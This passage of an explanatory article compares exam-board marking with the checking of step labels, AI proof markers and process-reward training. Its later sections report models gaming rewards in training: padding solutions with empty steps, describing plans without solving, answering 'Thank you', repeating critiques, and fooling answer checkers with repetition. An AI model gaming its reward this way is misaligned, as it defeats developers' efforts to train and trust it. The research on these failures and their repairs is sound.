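A stopping rule has to balance missing poor markers against stopping good ones. Suppose a marker gets through 1,000 one-mark answers, about 50 of which are seeds, answers that already have a definitive mark. A good marker disagrees with the definitive mark 3% of the time and a poor one 10% of the time. If the board stops anyone who disagrees on four or more seeds, it would stop about 75% of poor markers, but also about 6% of good ones. At the same seeding rate, a labeller who handles only 200 steps would see about ten seeds, too few to tell good labellers from poor ones reliably.

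Seeds for step labels also need to contain enough errors. If only 10% of the seeded steps are wrong, a labeller who passes everything will match 90% of them. Equal numbers of right and wrong steps would expose that labeller much sooner. But the agreement rate on such seeds would no longer estimate the rate in ordinary work, so the developer would need a separate random sample for that.

Some boards also use blind double marking, mostly for long answers. Two examiners mark a random selection of answers without seeing each other's marks. In one system, the student gets the higher mark if the two are within a set tolerance. In the other, the second examiner is always senior, and the senior examiner's mark stands.

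Giving the higher of two marks is generous to students, but developers shouldn't do the same for rewards. If two markers each pass an invalid step 10% of the time, independently of each other, taking the higher label would pass it 19% of the time. A model in training would then be rewarded for invalid steps nearly twice as often as with a single marker.

Splitting a script between several examiners also reduces error, because a severe examiner then affects only part of the total. In simulations by Holmes and colleagues, differences in the total mark were on average about 10% larger when one person marked the whole script. With AI solutions, splitting might not be worth the extra work, since anyone who labels step 12 has to read much of what came before it.

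### Which markers are accurate

According to Ofqual, examiners have on average 20 years of teaching experience and ten years of examining. Hiring labellers with that background would be expensive, and for school maths it may be unnecessary. Suto and Nadas compared experts, who had taught and examined, with graduates in relevant subjects who had done neither. The accuracy of the two groups differed significantly on only one of 20 maths questions and two of 13 physics questions, and those differences were small.

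However, a principal examiner led both the graduates and the experts, and everyone attended a standardisation meeting. The meetings improved the graduates' marking much more than the experts', particularly on questions that needed complex judgements. So the result supports hiring graduates and training them, but it is little evidence of how well untrained graduates would mark.

Asking markers how well they are marking is a poor substitute for checking their accuracy. In maths, the experts were more confident than the graduates, but confidence was unrelated to accuracy in either group. In physics, the more confident experts were more accurate, while the more confident graduates were less accurate. Accuracy also had no striking link to how long markers said they took or how well they thought they understood the mark scheme.

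Markers' accuracy on easy questions didn't predict their accuracy on hard ones in maths, although it did in physics. A developer who screens labellers with simple arithmetic might therefore learn little about how well they will spot a subtle gap in a proof. Seeds, the pre-marked solutions used to check labellers, should be as varied as the solutions the labellers will check.

A later study of biology marking by Suto, Nadas and Bell, summarised by Suto and colleagues, found that the best predictor of a marker's later agreement with the definitive marks was how much training they had needed to reach the minimum standard. General education came next, followed by education in the subject, teaching experience and, last, marking experience. Teams that test labellers after each round of practice already know how much training each one needed, and could use this to decide whom to check most often.

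It is less clear what the training should contain. AlphaPlus found that the evidence on which features of training improve accuracy was neither coherent nor strong. In at least one study, the markers who benefited from training disliked it. One sensible step is to explain the reasons for the definitive marks, because a marker who gives the right mark for the wrong reason can go wrong on the next answer. Yet in the survey reported in *Online standardisation*, fewer than half of examiners said they could see clear reasons for the marks.

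### Checks on human step labels

The most widely used datasets have some of these controls. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues gave every labeller 30 screening questions. In each later round, they gave all the labellers the same quality-control solutions and compared the results with their own labels. These checks work much like a board's qualifying test and its seeds. But Lightman and colleagues don't report how often two labellers agreed, so users of the data can't tell how many of its "negative" labels another labeller would have disputed.

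For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had several experts label each solution, and each expert had to pass a test before starting. In the hardest set, the first three experts all agreed on 48% of the flawed solutions. This is roughly the rate we would expect if each expert independently had a 78% chance of choosing the final label.

The team discarded solutions on which no three experts agreed. An exam board can't do that because every student needs a mark, so a senior examiner has to decide. Discarding disputed solutions gives a benchmark cleaner labels, but it also makes the benchmark easier than the solutions a PRM will score in use. Discarding them from training data removes the cases from which a PRM could learn most. Releasing the disputed solutions separately, with every expert's label, would avoid most of this loss.

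The Open Proof Corpus (2025), a collection of AI-written proofs judged by people, let its markers flag verdicts they were unsure of, much as an examiner might refer a puzzling answer to a senior colleague. The flags give a team a list of verdicts to recheck. But confidence tracked accuracy poorly in the maths marking study, so a team shouldn't assume that the unflagged verdicts are correct. That study asked about confidence in general, so flags on particular proofs may track accuracy better.

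In many other projects, a model writes the labels and the researchers check a small sample once. The PRO-Step team checked 50 solutions by hand, and Mukherjee and colleagues checked 71 samples. One check of that size can reveal a badly flawed method, but it can't show whether the labels get worse as the problems or the solutions change.

Researchers also publish little about what happens after a labeller fails a check. An exam board may stop the examiner from marking and correct their earlier work. A dataset's users would want to know whether its makers did the same or left the labeller's earlier work in the data. Double marking a random sample throughout a project would be just as valuable, and a project that labels hundreds of thousands of steps could label a few thousand of them twice.

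### Noise in Monte Carlo labels

Monte Carlo labels involve no human judgement, but they still vary. The two models that Yang, He and colleagues compared gave matching labels for 79% of steps, and for a smaller share in longer solutions. How far this exceeds chance agreement depends on how many steps the models labelled as wrong. Kappa would be 0.58 if each model labelled half the steps as wrong, but only 0.34 if each labelled a fifth as wrong.

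Some of this disagreement may be pure chance. Take the hard estimate, which labels a step right if any of N continuations succeeds. If each continuation succeeds with probability v, the chance of that label is

$$q = 1 - (1-v)^N$$

If a model labels a step as correct with probability q, two separate runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). When each of eight continuations has a 10% chance of reaching the correct answer, q is 0.57 and the runs disagree 49% of the time. When that chance is 50%, they disagree less than 1% of the time. The disagreements therefore occur mainly on steps from which the model rarely recovers, which include many of the mistakes the label is meant to catch.

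More continuations reduce this noise, but they also make the hard estimate more lenient. With 64 continuations, a false step from which the model recovers one time in ten (a value of 0.1) would be labelled "right" 99.9% of the time. The labels would be highly consistent even though the step is false. The soft estimate avoids this problem because it approaches 0.1 as N increases.

A second model disagrees because the step's true value differs between models, so more sampling can't remove the disagreement. Exam boards would call this a difference in what the markers are measuring, and it is closer to definitional uncertainty than to error.

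#### Filtering and correcting the labels

Consensus filtering keeps only the labels on which two methods agree. Pala and colleagues used it for part of PathFinder-PRM's data, with a language model's judgment as the second method. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, both methods had to find the same first error, which left about 40% of the data.

This works less well when the two methods make the same mistakes. Suppose each mislabels 15% of steps. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on about 75% of steps, and only 3% of those labels are wrong. But if both are wrong on the same 5% of steps, they agree on 80%, and just over 6% of those labels are wrong. The methods agree more often in the second case, but the labels are worse, so a high agreement rate is not enough to show that a filter is working.

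The two methods may also disagree when neither has made a mistake. In the 60p question from the GCSE paper, "9 × 25 = 250" is false but harmless, so a language model should call it wrong, but most continuations still reach 12. Consensus filtering would discard that step, along with valid steps that lead into algebra the model can't finish. It would keep only steps where correctness and step value agree, and a PRM trained only on those might not learn to distinguish correctness from step value.

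*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* tries to repair labels instead of discarding them. A language model looks for later corrections, and the PRM revises doubtful labels during training according to its own confidence. This keeps more of the data, but it resembles letting an examiner change the definitive marks to match their own marking. If the first labels are consistently biased, the PRM may be confidently wrong in the same direction.

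The developer could check either approach independently against a few hundred steps that people have labelled carefully. The developer should choose these steps at random from all the steps, including those that the filter removed or the PRM relabelled, and keep them out of training. Comparing the careful human labels with the labels from before and after filtering or relabelling would show whether the approach had removed mistakes or only disagreement.

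## Using AI models as markers

Many step labels and reward scores now come from language models instead of people. Before relying on these models, a developer needs to know how closely their marks match those of experts and what kinds of mistakes they make, just as an exam board would want to know about a new examiner.

In most studies, the model receives a problem and a candidate solution, sometimes with a reference solution and a mark scheme. It writes out its reasons and gives a mark, usually out of seven for a competition proof. Depending on the prompt, it marks each item in the scheme or gives one overall mark.

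### Olympiad proofs with and without a scheme

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models on solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They made each solution by taking a correct one, picking a target mark at random, and adding errors that should reduce it to that mark under an existing marking scheme. More than a third of the errors were logical gaps, and most of the rest were misapplied theorems, conceptual errors or calculation mistakes.

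Two experts marked all 48 solutions independently, then discussed them and agreed a final mark for each. Their independent marks were identical on 58% of the solutions and within one mark of each other on 85%, with a weighted kappa of 0.76.

No model reached 0.70. The best result was about 0.66 with the marking scheme and reference solution, and 0.53 without them. The gap between models and experts is probably wider than these figures suggest, because the researchers compared the models with the agreed marks but the experts with each other. The experts had each helped to set the agreed marks, so they would presumably match those marks more closely than they matched each other.

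The table shows weighted kappa for seven of the models, averaged over single attempts. The last column shows how much, on average, the model's mark exceeded the agreed mark when the model had both documents.

| Model | Kappa without scheme | Kappa with scheme | Overmarking with scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.40 | 0.63 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.37 | 0.47 | 1.4 |
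| GPT-5 Mini | 0.46 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.45 | 0.29 | 1.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.9 |

Of the 14 models that marked both with and without the scheme, ten did better with it and four did worse. GPT-5 Mini's loss was smaller than the usual variation between its attempts, but the other three losses were larger. With only 48 solutions to six problems, small differences between models mean little. The study also left out the strongest models of late 2026, which may mark better.

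On ProofBench, the set of AI-written competition proofs, a marking scheme helped every model. Ma and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 came within one mark of the experts on 50% of proofs when it had only the problem and the proof. A reference solution raised this to 65%, a scheme to 73%, and both to 77%. When two experts marked the same proof, they were within one mark of each other 87.5% of the time.

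The scheme also had opposite effects on leniency in the two studies. On ProofBench, o3 overmarked by 0.9 marks on average without the scheme or reference solution, and by almost nothing with both. In the olympiad study, 18 of the 20 model set-ups overmarked with the scheme, and several undermarked without it. The difference may lie in how the solutions were made. A damaged solution keeps much of the structure and wording of the correct proof, which the scheme also describes, so a model that marks by resemblance would give it too many marks. Ospanov and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With the scheme and reference solution, Qwen3.5-27B had a weighted kappa of 0.80 on ProofBench but only 0.36 on USAMO solutions.

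A marking scheme seems to matter less when the marker only has to decide whether a proof is valid. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters judged 204 competition proofs. Of the proofs it passed, only 23% were valid when it had no scheme and 24% when it had one. A scheme mainly shows how much credit to give an incomplete proof, which a right-or-wrong verdict doesn't require.

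### Credit for work that rests on an error

The most striking failure in the olympiad study was on a geometry proof that the experts gave two marks out of seven. Without the marking scheme, Kimi-K2.5 gave it an average of 1.94 over 16 attempts and listed four flaws, including a false claim that a certain quadrilateral is always a rectangle. With the scheme and reference solution, it gave the proof seven marks in all 16 attempts. It even gave credit for proving that a point M is the centre of the circle through three other points, although without the scheme it had found that the steps leading to this claim were missing or false.

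Ospanov and colleagues chose this example because the gap was so large. They give six such cases, two each from Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-8B, which they call smaller models. The effect was much weaker over all 48 solutions, where the scheme raised Kimi-K2.5's average error from 1.88 to 2.23 marks, GPT-5 Mini's from 1.77 to 1.92 and Qwen3-8B's from 2.44 to 3.07. Qwen3.5-27B, which isn't in any of the six cases, also did worse with the scheme.

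Their explanation is that these models tick each item separately. The prompt with the scheme asked for a mark on every item, while the prompt without it asked for one overall mark, which forces a model to consider how an early error affects the rest. A proof that applies the right theorem to the wrong object still contains the words the model checks for under the scheme.

Separate ticking can't fully explain the overmarking. Ospanov and colleagues also tried a prompt that supplied the same documents but asked the model to check every step and give one overall mark. Kimi-K2.5 still overmarked by 2.9 marks on average.

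The researchers report that larger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, take an early error into account when marking later items. But their results for Gemini 3 Pro show that a leading model can fail to do so. In one worthless solution to the sixth problem, the student sets up the wrong graph (a network of points and links) and applies a theorem to it. Gemini 3 Pro penalised the faulty graph but gave full credit for two later items that relied on it. Its average mark was 5.25.

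Exam boards use dependent marks, such as AQA's M1dep, which a student can earn only after earning an earlier mark. The scheme for the first USAMO problem lists four items but doesn't show which depend on which. When Ospanov and colleagues set the target marks, however, they also deducted marks on other items for errors in fundamental steps. The models may therefore have lacked a rule that the experts applied.

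After the model has marked each item, a program could enforce such a rule by giving no marks for the later items if the graph is wrong. This would have removed most of Gemini's undeserved marks in that example. It would not have helped with Kimi-K2.5's geometry proof, because the model had credited the faulty step, so the rule would not have been triggered.

Ma and colleagues have tried something close to dependent marks by including caps on the total in their marking schemes. In the scheme for one polynomial problem, a proof with a flawed lemma can earn at most five marks, no matter which other items the marker ticks. They tested the schemes as a whole, so the results don't show how much the caps contribute.

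### Too little credit after a mistake

A model can also make the opposite error and penalise later work too heavily. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied marking in a proof-based undergraduate computer science course, using 30 students' answers to a hard question with five linked parts. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and OpenAI's o3-mini each marked every answer by choosing from a list of descriptions of its quality. Two copies of the model marked each part with the earlier parts in view, and a third copy chose between their verdicts.

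The table shows how often each pair chose the same description:

| Part | The two assistants | Graduate assistant and model | Undergraduate assistant and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| B | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| C | 73% | 63% | 63% |
| D | 70% | 67% | 47% |
| E | 93% | 33% | 33% |

Part E doesn't seem to have been unusually hard to mark, since the assistants agreed on it more often than on C or D. When the model disagreed with them, it had often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than they did. Mahinpei and colleagues think the assistants took account of earlier mistakes when marking later parts, as an examiner does with follow-through, while the model applied the descriptions rigidly.

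That reading is plausible, but the agreement rates alone can't confirm it. The study doesn't report how many of the disagreements on part E involved an error carried forward, and some could have come from a vague boundary between "major" and "minor" mistakes. A direct test would be to correct a student's answer to an early part, change only the carried-forward values in the later parts, and see whether the model's marks for those parts rise.

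If the reading is right, o3-mini gave less credit than the assistants would have, while Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave more than the olympiad experts would have. A general instruction to be stricter or more lenient would correct one error and make the other worse. For each question, the marker needs a rule, like those exam boards provide, that states which later marks a solution can still earn after a mistake. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend writing a course's conventions into the model's instructions, but they didn't test the effect.

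Part of the study suggests that the model was better at explaining faults than at deciding how many marks to deduct for them. Another 13 assistants ranked comments on students' answers without knowing who had written them. Where both human markers had left comments, the assistants put the model's first in 28 of 81 rankings, more often than either human marker's.

### Severity and unfamiliar methods

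The model also marked students harshly for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip. It sometimes gave lower marks to approaches that differed from the instructor's solution.

Changing the instructions can make a model mark less severely. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mark 28 scripts from a seven-question undergraduate exam. Their strict prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification. Preliminary marking with it was too harsh, so they added a liberal prompt that told the models to give credit for valid ideas despite poor notation or presentation, but not to assume any reasoning the student hadn't written down.

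The liberal prompt brought all six models closer to the human marks. Their average error per question fell from 2.2–2.5 marks to 1.9–2.1. That is still large, since the human marks on a question spanned only about four to ten marks. Even the best models matched the human mark exactly only 22% of the time.

Marking with smaller errors did not always rank the students more accurately. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the exam total fell from 12.7 to 8.0 marks, but the correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. A marker who takes ten marks off every student makes large errors but still ranks the students perfectly. Giving some students more extra credit than others can reduce the average error while making the ranking worse. A developer who uses marks to choose between solutions should therefore check the ranking as well as the average error.

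The size of the improvement may also be specific to this exam, because Sapkota and Murshed wrote the liberal prompt after seeing how the strict one performed. A more lenient prompt could make marking less accurate elsewhere. In the NVIDIA study, the share of passed proofs that were valid ranged from 18% to 58% when only the prompt changed, and it was lowest with the most lenient prompt.

Ma and colleagues gave the model the mark scheme, a reference solution and the exam boards' instruction to credit any valid approach, which allowed it to match valid alternative steps to equivalent items in the scheme. With this flexible instruction, o3's average error was 0.96 marks, compared with 1.10 under an instruction that penalised any departure from the scheme. Two weaker markers, Gemini-2.5-Pro and o4-mini, did better with the strict instruction. Recognising that an unfamiliar step is equivalent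 to an expected one takes mathematical judgement, and a model without enough of it may mark more accurately by sticking to the scheme.

RefGrader, a marking system from a different team, instead looks for a reference solution that resembles the candidate's. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, collected several correct solutions to each problem from an online maths forum. Their system then works in five stages:

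1. A model sorts the reference solutions into groups that use similar approaches.
2. It finds the group closest to the candidate's solution.
3. It breaks a reference solution from that group into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divides seven marks among those steps.
5. It marks the candidate's solution against the resulting scheme.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the marker, adding a similar reference solution and building a marking scheme raised weighted kappa from 0.36 to 0.73 on AI-written solutions to 2025 olympiad problems, and from 0.43 to 0.72 on a second set of 90 solutions. The starting figures come from a single request with no reference solution. Adding the reference solution without a scheme gave 0.42 and 0.55, so most of the gain came from building the scheme.

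The system needs a reference solution that uses roughly the same method as the solution being marked. It would still match a proof that uses a new method to the nearest group, and the model might then mark that proof against a scheme for a different argument.

### Marking the same solution more than once

Averaging several attempts reduces random variation in a model's marks, but not an error that it makes every time. Suppose a model overmarks a solution by b marks on average, and its attempts vary around that average with standard deviation σ. If the attempts vary independently, the typical (root mean square) error of the average of n attempts is

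$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

If an AI marker has a bias of b = 2 marks and its attempts vary with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 marks, the typical error is 2.06 marks for a single attempt and 2.00 marks for the average of 16 attempts.

Gemini 3 Pro behaved much like this in the olympiad study. All 16 attempts gave the same mark on 38 of the 48 solutions, and taking the most common mark did not reduce the average error. Ma and colleagues did get a small benefit from repeated marking with o3, which was less biased to begin with. Their best system, ProofGrader, gives o3 the scheme, the reference solution and the flexible instruction, and takes the median of five marks.

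Combining different markers has had mixed results. Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the marks from four versions of their workflow and cut the average error on their second set from 1.19 to 1.11 marks. Mahdavi and colleagues at NVIDIA found that averaging the verdicts of different models usually did no better than the best single model.

Ospanov and colleagues designed MABGrader to make the attempts differ more. The model writes the strongest case it can for each mark from 0 to 7. It then scores how well these cases fit the solution, using more of its 16 checks on those that look promising. Ties go to the lower mark. On the worthless solution with the faulty graph, Gemini 3 Pro gave the case for 0 the highest score, because the case for 6 depended on the claim that the student later corrected the mistake.

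Most of the benefit seems to come from making a case for every possible mark. With Qwen3.5-27B, checking all eight cases five times each gave a weighted kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.57 for the full system and 0.30 when the model marked directly. Ospanov and colleagues tuned one setting of the system on the same 48 solutions, so the results may be slightly inflated.

The table compares these changes by average error, on a scale of seven marks:

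| Change | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a scheme and reference solution | o3, ProofBench | 1.68 | 0.96 |
| Take the median of five attempts | o3, ProofBench | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Give a verdict and list errors before marking | o3, ProofBench | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Give a verdict and list errors before marking | o4-mini, ProofBench | 1.37 | 1.25 |
| Use RefGrader | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 olympiads | 2.32 | 1.26 |
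| Take the most common of 16 marks | Gemini 3 Pro, damaged solutions | 1.66 | 1.68 |
| Argue for every mark | Gemini 3 Pro, damaged solutions | 1.66 | 1.28 |

The tests differ in difficulty, so only the change within each row is meaningful. Giving the model a marking scheme that fits the solution produced the largest gains, while repeating the same request achieved little.

ProofGrader's marks are also good enough to help select proofs. For each of 29 problems, Ma and colleagues had it choose the best of 16 proofs. The experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 out of 7, compared with 4.62 for the best available proofs. A version of o3 that judged proofs only as right or wrong chose proofs that averaged 2.48.

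### Training a model to mark

Ospanov and colleagues trained models much as exam boards train markers, on solutions with marks already attached. Claude Opus 4.6 had made the 200 damaged solutions and checked that they deserved their target marks. Training a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on these solutions raised its weighted kappa on ProofBench from 0.70 to 0.79. Much of what it learned may have been how strictly to mark, since its average overmarking fell from 1.1 marks to 0.15. The kappa of the 27-billion-parameter version rose only from 0.80 to 0.81.

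Training can also teach a marker to rely on presentation. At NVIDIA, Mahdavi and colleagues rewarded a model for matching human verdicts on about 3,000 proofs. Among the proofs it passed, the share that were valid rose from 23% to 54%. They also had the model judge solutions with a checkable final answer, half of them right and half wrong. Among those it passed, the share with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within normal variation. They suspect the model had mainly learned to spot features such as missing justifications, without getting much better at checking the mathematics.

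### Seeds and senior markers for models

AI markers need seeds (solutions with agreed marks, mixed in to check the marker) as much as human markers do. A model doesn't get tired, but its marking may become less accurate when the solutions come from a newer system or when its provider updates the model.

The seeds need to include many convincing but flawed solutions. Mahdavi and colleagues at NVIDIA asked GPT-5 to judge 48 flawed proofs of two hard USAMO problems, and it passed seven of them. Taking a majority of five verdicts didn't solve the problem, nor did supplying a reference solution. An error rate of 15% matters because valid proofs of hard problems are rare. If 20 out of 1,000 proofs were valid and GPT-5 passed all of them, at that rate it would also pass about 143 flawed ones, so only 12% of the proofs it passed would be valid.

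With 48 flawed proofs, the rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a developer who wanted a precise figure would need several hundred such proofs.

Seeds should also prevent a marker from succeeding through irrelevant clues. The NVIDIA team wrote a rule that ignores the mathematics. It rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", passes any other proof that contains three hyphens in a row, and rejects everything else. On the Open Proof Corpus, this rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because AI-written geometry proofs were often wrong, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the valid proofs, used hyphens to separate sections. A balanced set of seeds would contain both valid and flawed solutions on each topic and from each source.

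Sapkota and Murshed propose sending doubtful cases from an AI marker back to the instructor, much as human markers refer them to a senior examiner. The instructor would first mark a small set of answers to calibrate the model, and a second check would then compare the model's marks across similar answers. Their experiment tested only the marking prompts, not this arrangement.

The difficulty is deciding which cases are doubtful. Looking for disagreement between repeated markings would miss the worst errors, since Kimi-K2.5 gave the flawed geometry proof seven marks every time. A large difference between the marks a model gives with and without the scheme might be a more useful warning. The difference was five marks for that proof, and the check would require only one extra marking of each solution.

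This check would work only for models that mark sensibly without a scheme. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V3.2 undermarked by an average of 2.8 marks without a scheme and overmarked by an average of 2.1 with one, so the check would refer far too many solutions. A developer could test the check on solutions that experts have already marked, and count how many serious errors it catches and how many sound marks it refers.

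## Turning marks into a training reward

An exam board uses each mark once, when it adds up a student's total. If one student in 1,000 writes something the mark scheme wrongly rewards, that student gains a mark and little else changes. In training, the reward makes the model more likely to write the same thing again and be rewarded again. Suppose one solution in 1,000 exploits a fault in the scheme, and each round of training raises the odds of this by 10%. After about 73 rounds, half of the model's solutions would exploit it.

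Rare faults also show up quickly in training because the model writes so many solutions. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, sampled 8,192 solutions per batch for their smaller models, so a one-in-1,000 fault would turn up about eight times in each. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become easier to exploit the less they rest on independent evidence. A designer therefore has to ask what a model could gain by changing its solutions to suit each marking rule.

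### Combining step scores

The rule that turns many step scores into one reward can create such a fault even when the scores are reasonable. Take a correct four-step solution in which a PRM gives every step 0.98. Now add ten steps that are valid but pointless, such as "7.75 = 7.75", and suppose the PRM gives each of these 0.98 too. The table compares six rules on both versions, and on versions in which one of the first three steps is wrong and scores 0.2:

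| Rule | Four good steps | Ten pointless steps added | One of the four wrong | One wrong, ten pointless steps added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for each valid step | 4 | 14 | 3 | 13 |
| Average score | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Product of scores | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Minimum score | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Last step's score | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Fixed four-mark scheme | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

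Under the sum, a padded solution with a mistake earns more than three times as much as a short correct one. Under the average, padding doesn't raise the reward for a perfect solution, but it does dilute a mistake. Every extra step lowers the product, so a model could gain by leaving out steps that the argument needs. The last step's score doesn't reflect the mistake here because the PRM scores local validity, but it would if the PRM scored prefix correctness. Under both the minimum and the fixed scheme, a mistake lowers the reward and padding has no effect, but only the fixed scheme distinguishes one mistake from three.

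How to combine step scores also depends on what they mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes the product or minimum as acceptable when each score is the probability that a step is correct. Monte Carlo scores already estimate the chance of reaching a correct final answer, so multiplying them counts that chance repeatedly. For PRMs trained on such scores, selecting solutions by the last step's score worked significantly better than using the product or minimum. But a PRM used this way is close to a predictor of whether the final answer is correct.

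For other PRMs, switching between some of these rules has made little difference to accuracy. Gadetsky and colleagues found that using the last step's score was only marginally better than using the product. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that the average did slightly better than the minimum, but it uses the minimum because one error invalidates a proof.

Two rules for combining scores can be about equally accurate yet choose different solutions. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, compared the product with the geometric mean, which removes the effect of length by taking the nth root of the product of n scores. With one widely used PRM, the two rules chose different solutions on 216 of 500 competition problems, yet got 372 and 369 answers right. Zheng also copied one of 32 solutions, deleted a step from the copy, and put it in place of another solution. Across seven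 scoring models and two sets of problems, this changed the chosen solution about 10 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean or the minimum. For the widely used PRM, though, the difference was one or two points and could have been due to chance.

All these results are about choosing among finished solutions, where a poor rule occasionally leads to a bad choice. But a model in training can adapt to the rule.

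### Padding in practice

Gao and colleagues found that rewarding the sum of step scores can make a model less accurate. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems. When they rewarded only right answers, its accuracy on competition problems rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they also rewarded the sum of the PRM's step scores, accuracy instead fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

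The model had learned to write long strings of tiny steps, some only a word or an emoji. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and went on to "Step ready" and "Step nothing", for a total reward of about 146. The PRM correctly gave the later steps low scores, between 0.1 and 0.2. But the reward was the sum of the step scores, so the model could always increase it by adding more steps.

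Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to 0. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scored 0.98 would earn nothing and a step that scored 0.2 would lose 0.7. Good steps no longer add to the total, so padding can't increase it.

The other repair gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. If a solution has K steps and the last earns only the answer reward, the process rewards add up to

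$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+\dots+(r_{K-2}-r_{K-1})+r_{K-1}=r_1$$

All the later scores cancel, so the total doesn't depend on the number of steps. The process rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's own score, so training still favours good steps over bad ones. With both repairs, accuracy reached 31.4%, less than one percentage point higher than with training on answers alone.

Models can pad other kinds of writing too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques of other models' responses and earned a process reward for matching the points people had made. Late in training, it began repeating identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its verdicts became less accurate. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

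A reward for length does not always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that gave a single bonus of 3 for writing at least three lines of reasoning. The trained model wrote about six lines on average, and its correct answers had more lines and more arithmetic per line than its wrong ones. This suggests the lines were not filler, though the audit could have missed subtler tricks. The bonus also did not increase after three lines, so it gave the model no reason to write more.

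### Credit based on the worst step

Training methods usually credit a step with its own reward plus all the rewards that come after it. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, identify this as the main reason models exploit PRMs. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest reward instead. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the credit for step t is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

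Suppose a PRM gives positive scores to good steps and negative scores to bad ones, and the second of four steps is wrong:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Credit under a sum | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Credit under PURE | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Summing the rewards gives the wrong step positive credit because two good steps follow it. Ten more good steps would raise its credit from 1 to 10. PURE penalises the mistake no matter how much correct work follows. It also penalises the correct first step for leading to the mistake, whereas Liu and colleagues reward the work before an error.

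In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on the sum of step scores collapsed by the 25th update. The model learned to write about how it would approach a problem without solving it, because those steps scored well. By update 80, it averaged around 30% on five sets of problems, compared with 39.5% before training. The same PRM with worst-step credit raised the average to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from checking answers. On one of the sets, it matched answer-based training in about 30% as many updates.

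Combining the PRM with answer checks on a tenth of the problems averaged 53.3%, but most of its advantage over either reward alone came from one small test. On 40 problems from the 2023 AMC, a US competition, the combination got nine more right than either reward alone. Without that test, all three methods would average between 45% and 46%. The advantage probably isn't all luck, because the combination also did best on the other two models, beating answer checks by about three or four points.

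Worst-step credit delayed gaming but didn't prevent it. At about update 270, the model trained only on PRM scores began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it scored these openings as harmless even though no mathematics followed. The published 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the model, so it doesn't reflect this later decline.

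An examiner would give the answer "Thank you" no marks because it does nothing that the mark scheme rewards. A training reward based on the minimum step score only penalises faults, so an answer that attempts nothing may avoid any penalty. Positive marking, which exam boards adopted for students, therefore protects a training reward against empty answers, provided that the list of marks is fixed.

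Models can exploit answer checking too. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in the combined method, the model began producing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker marked correct, and training collapsed within five updates of the first ones. They tried giving such responses no reward, but the model then produced kinds of repetition that their detector missed.

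### Exam rules that resist gaming

The simplest protection in a mark scheme is that a student can earn each mark only once. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar rule to models. It measures the model's confidence in the correct answer after each step, and rewards a step only if that confidence exceeds every earlier level. If confidence goes from 20% to 50%, drops to 40%, returns to 50% and then reaches 80%, only the first and last changes earn a reward. A model therefore can't be rewarded twice for the same progress by becoming less confident and then recovering. Unlike a mark, this reward does not require the step to be valid, and an unjustified hint at the answer could raise the model's confidence as much as a proof.

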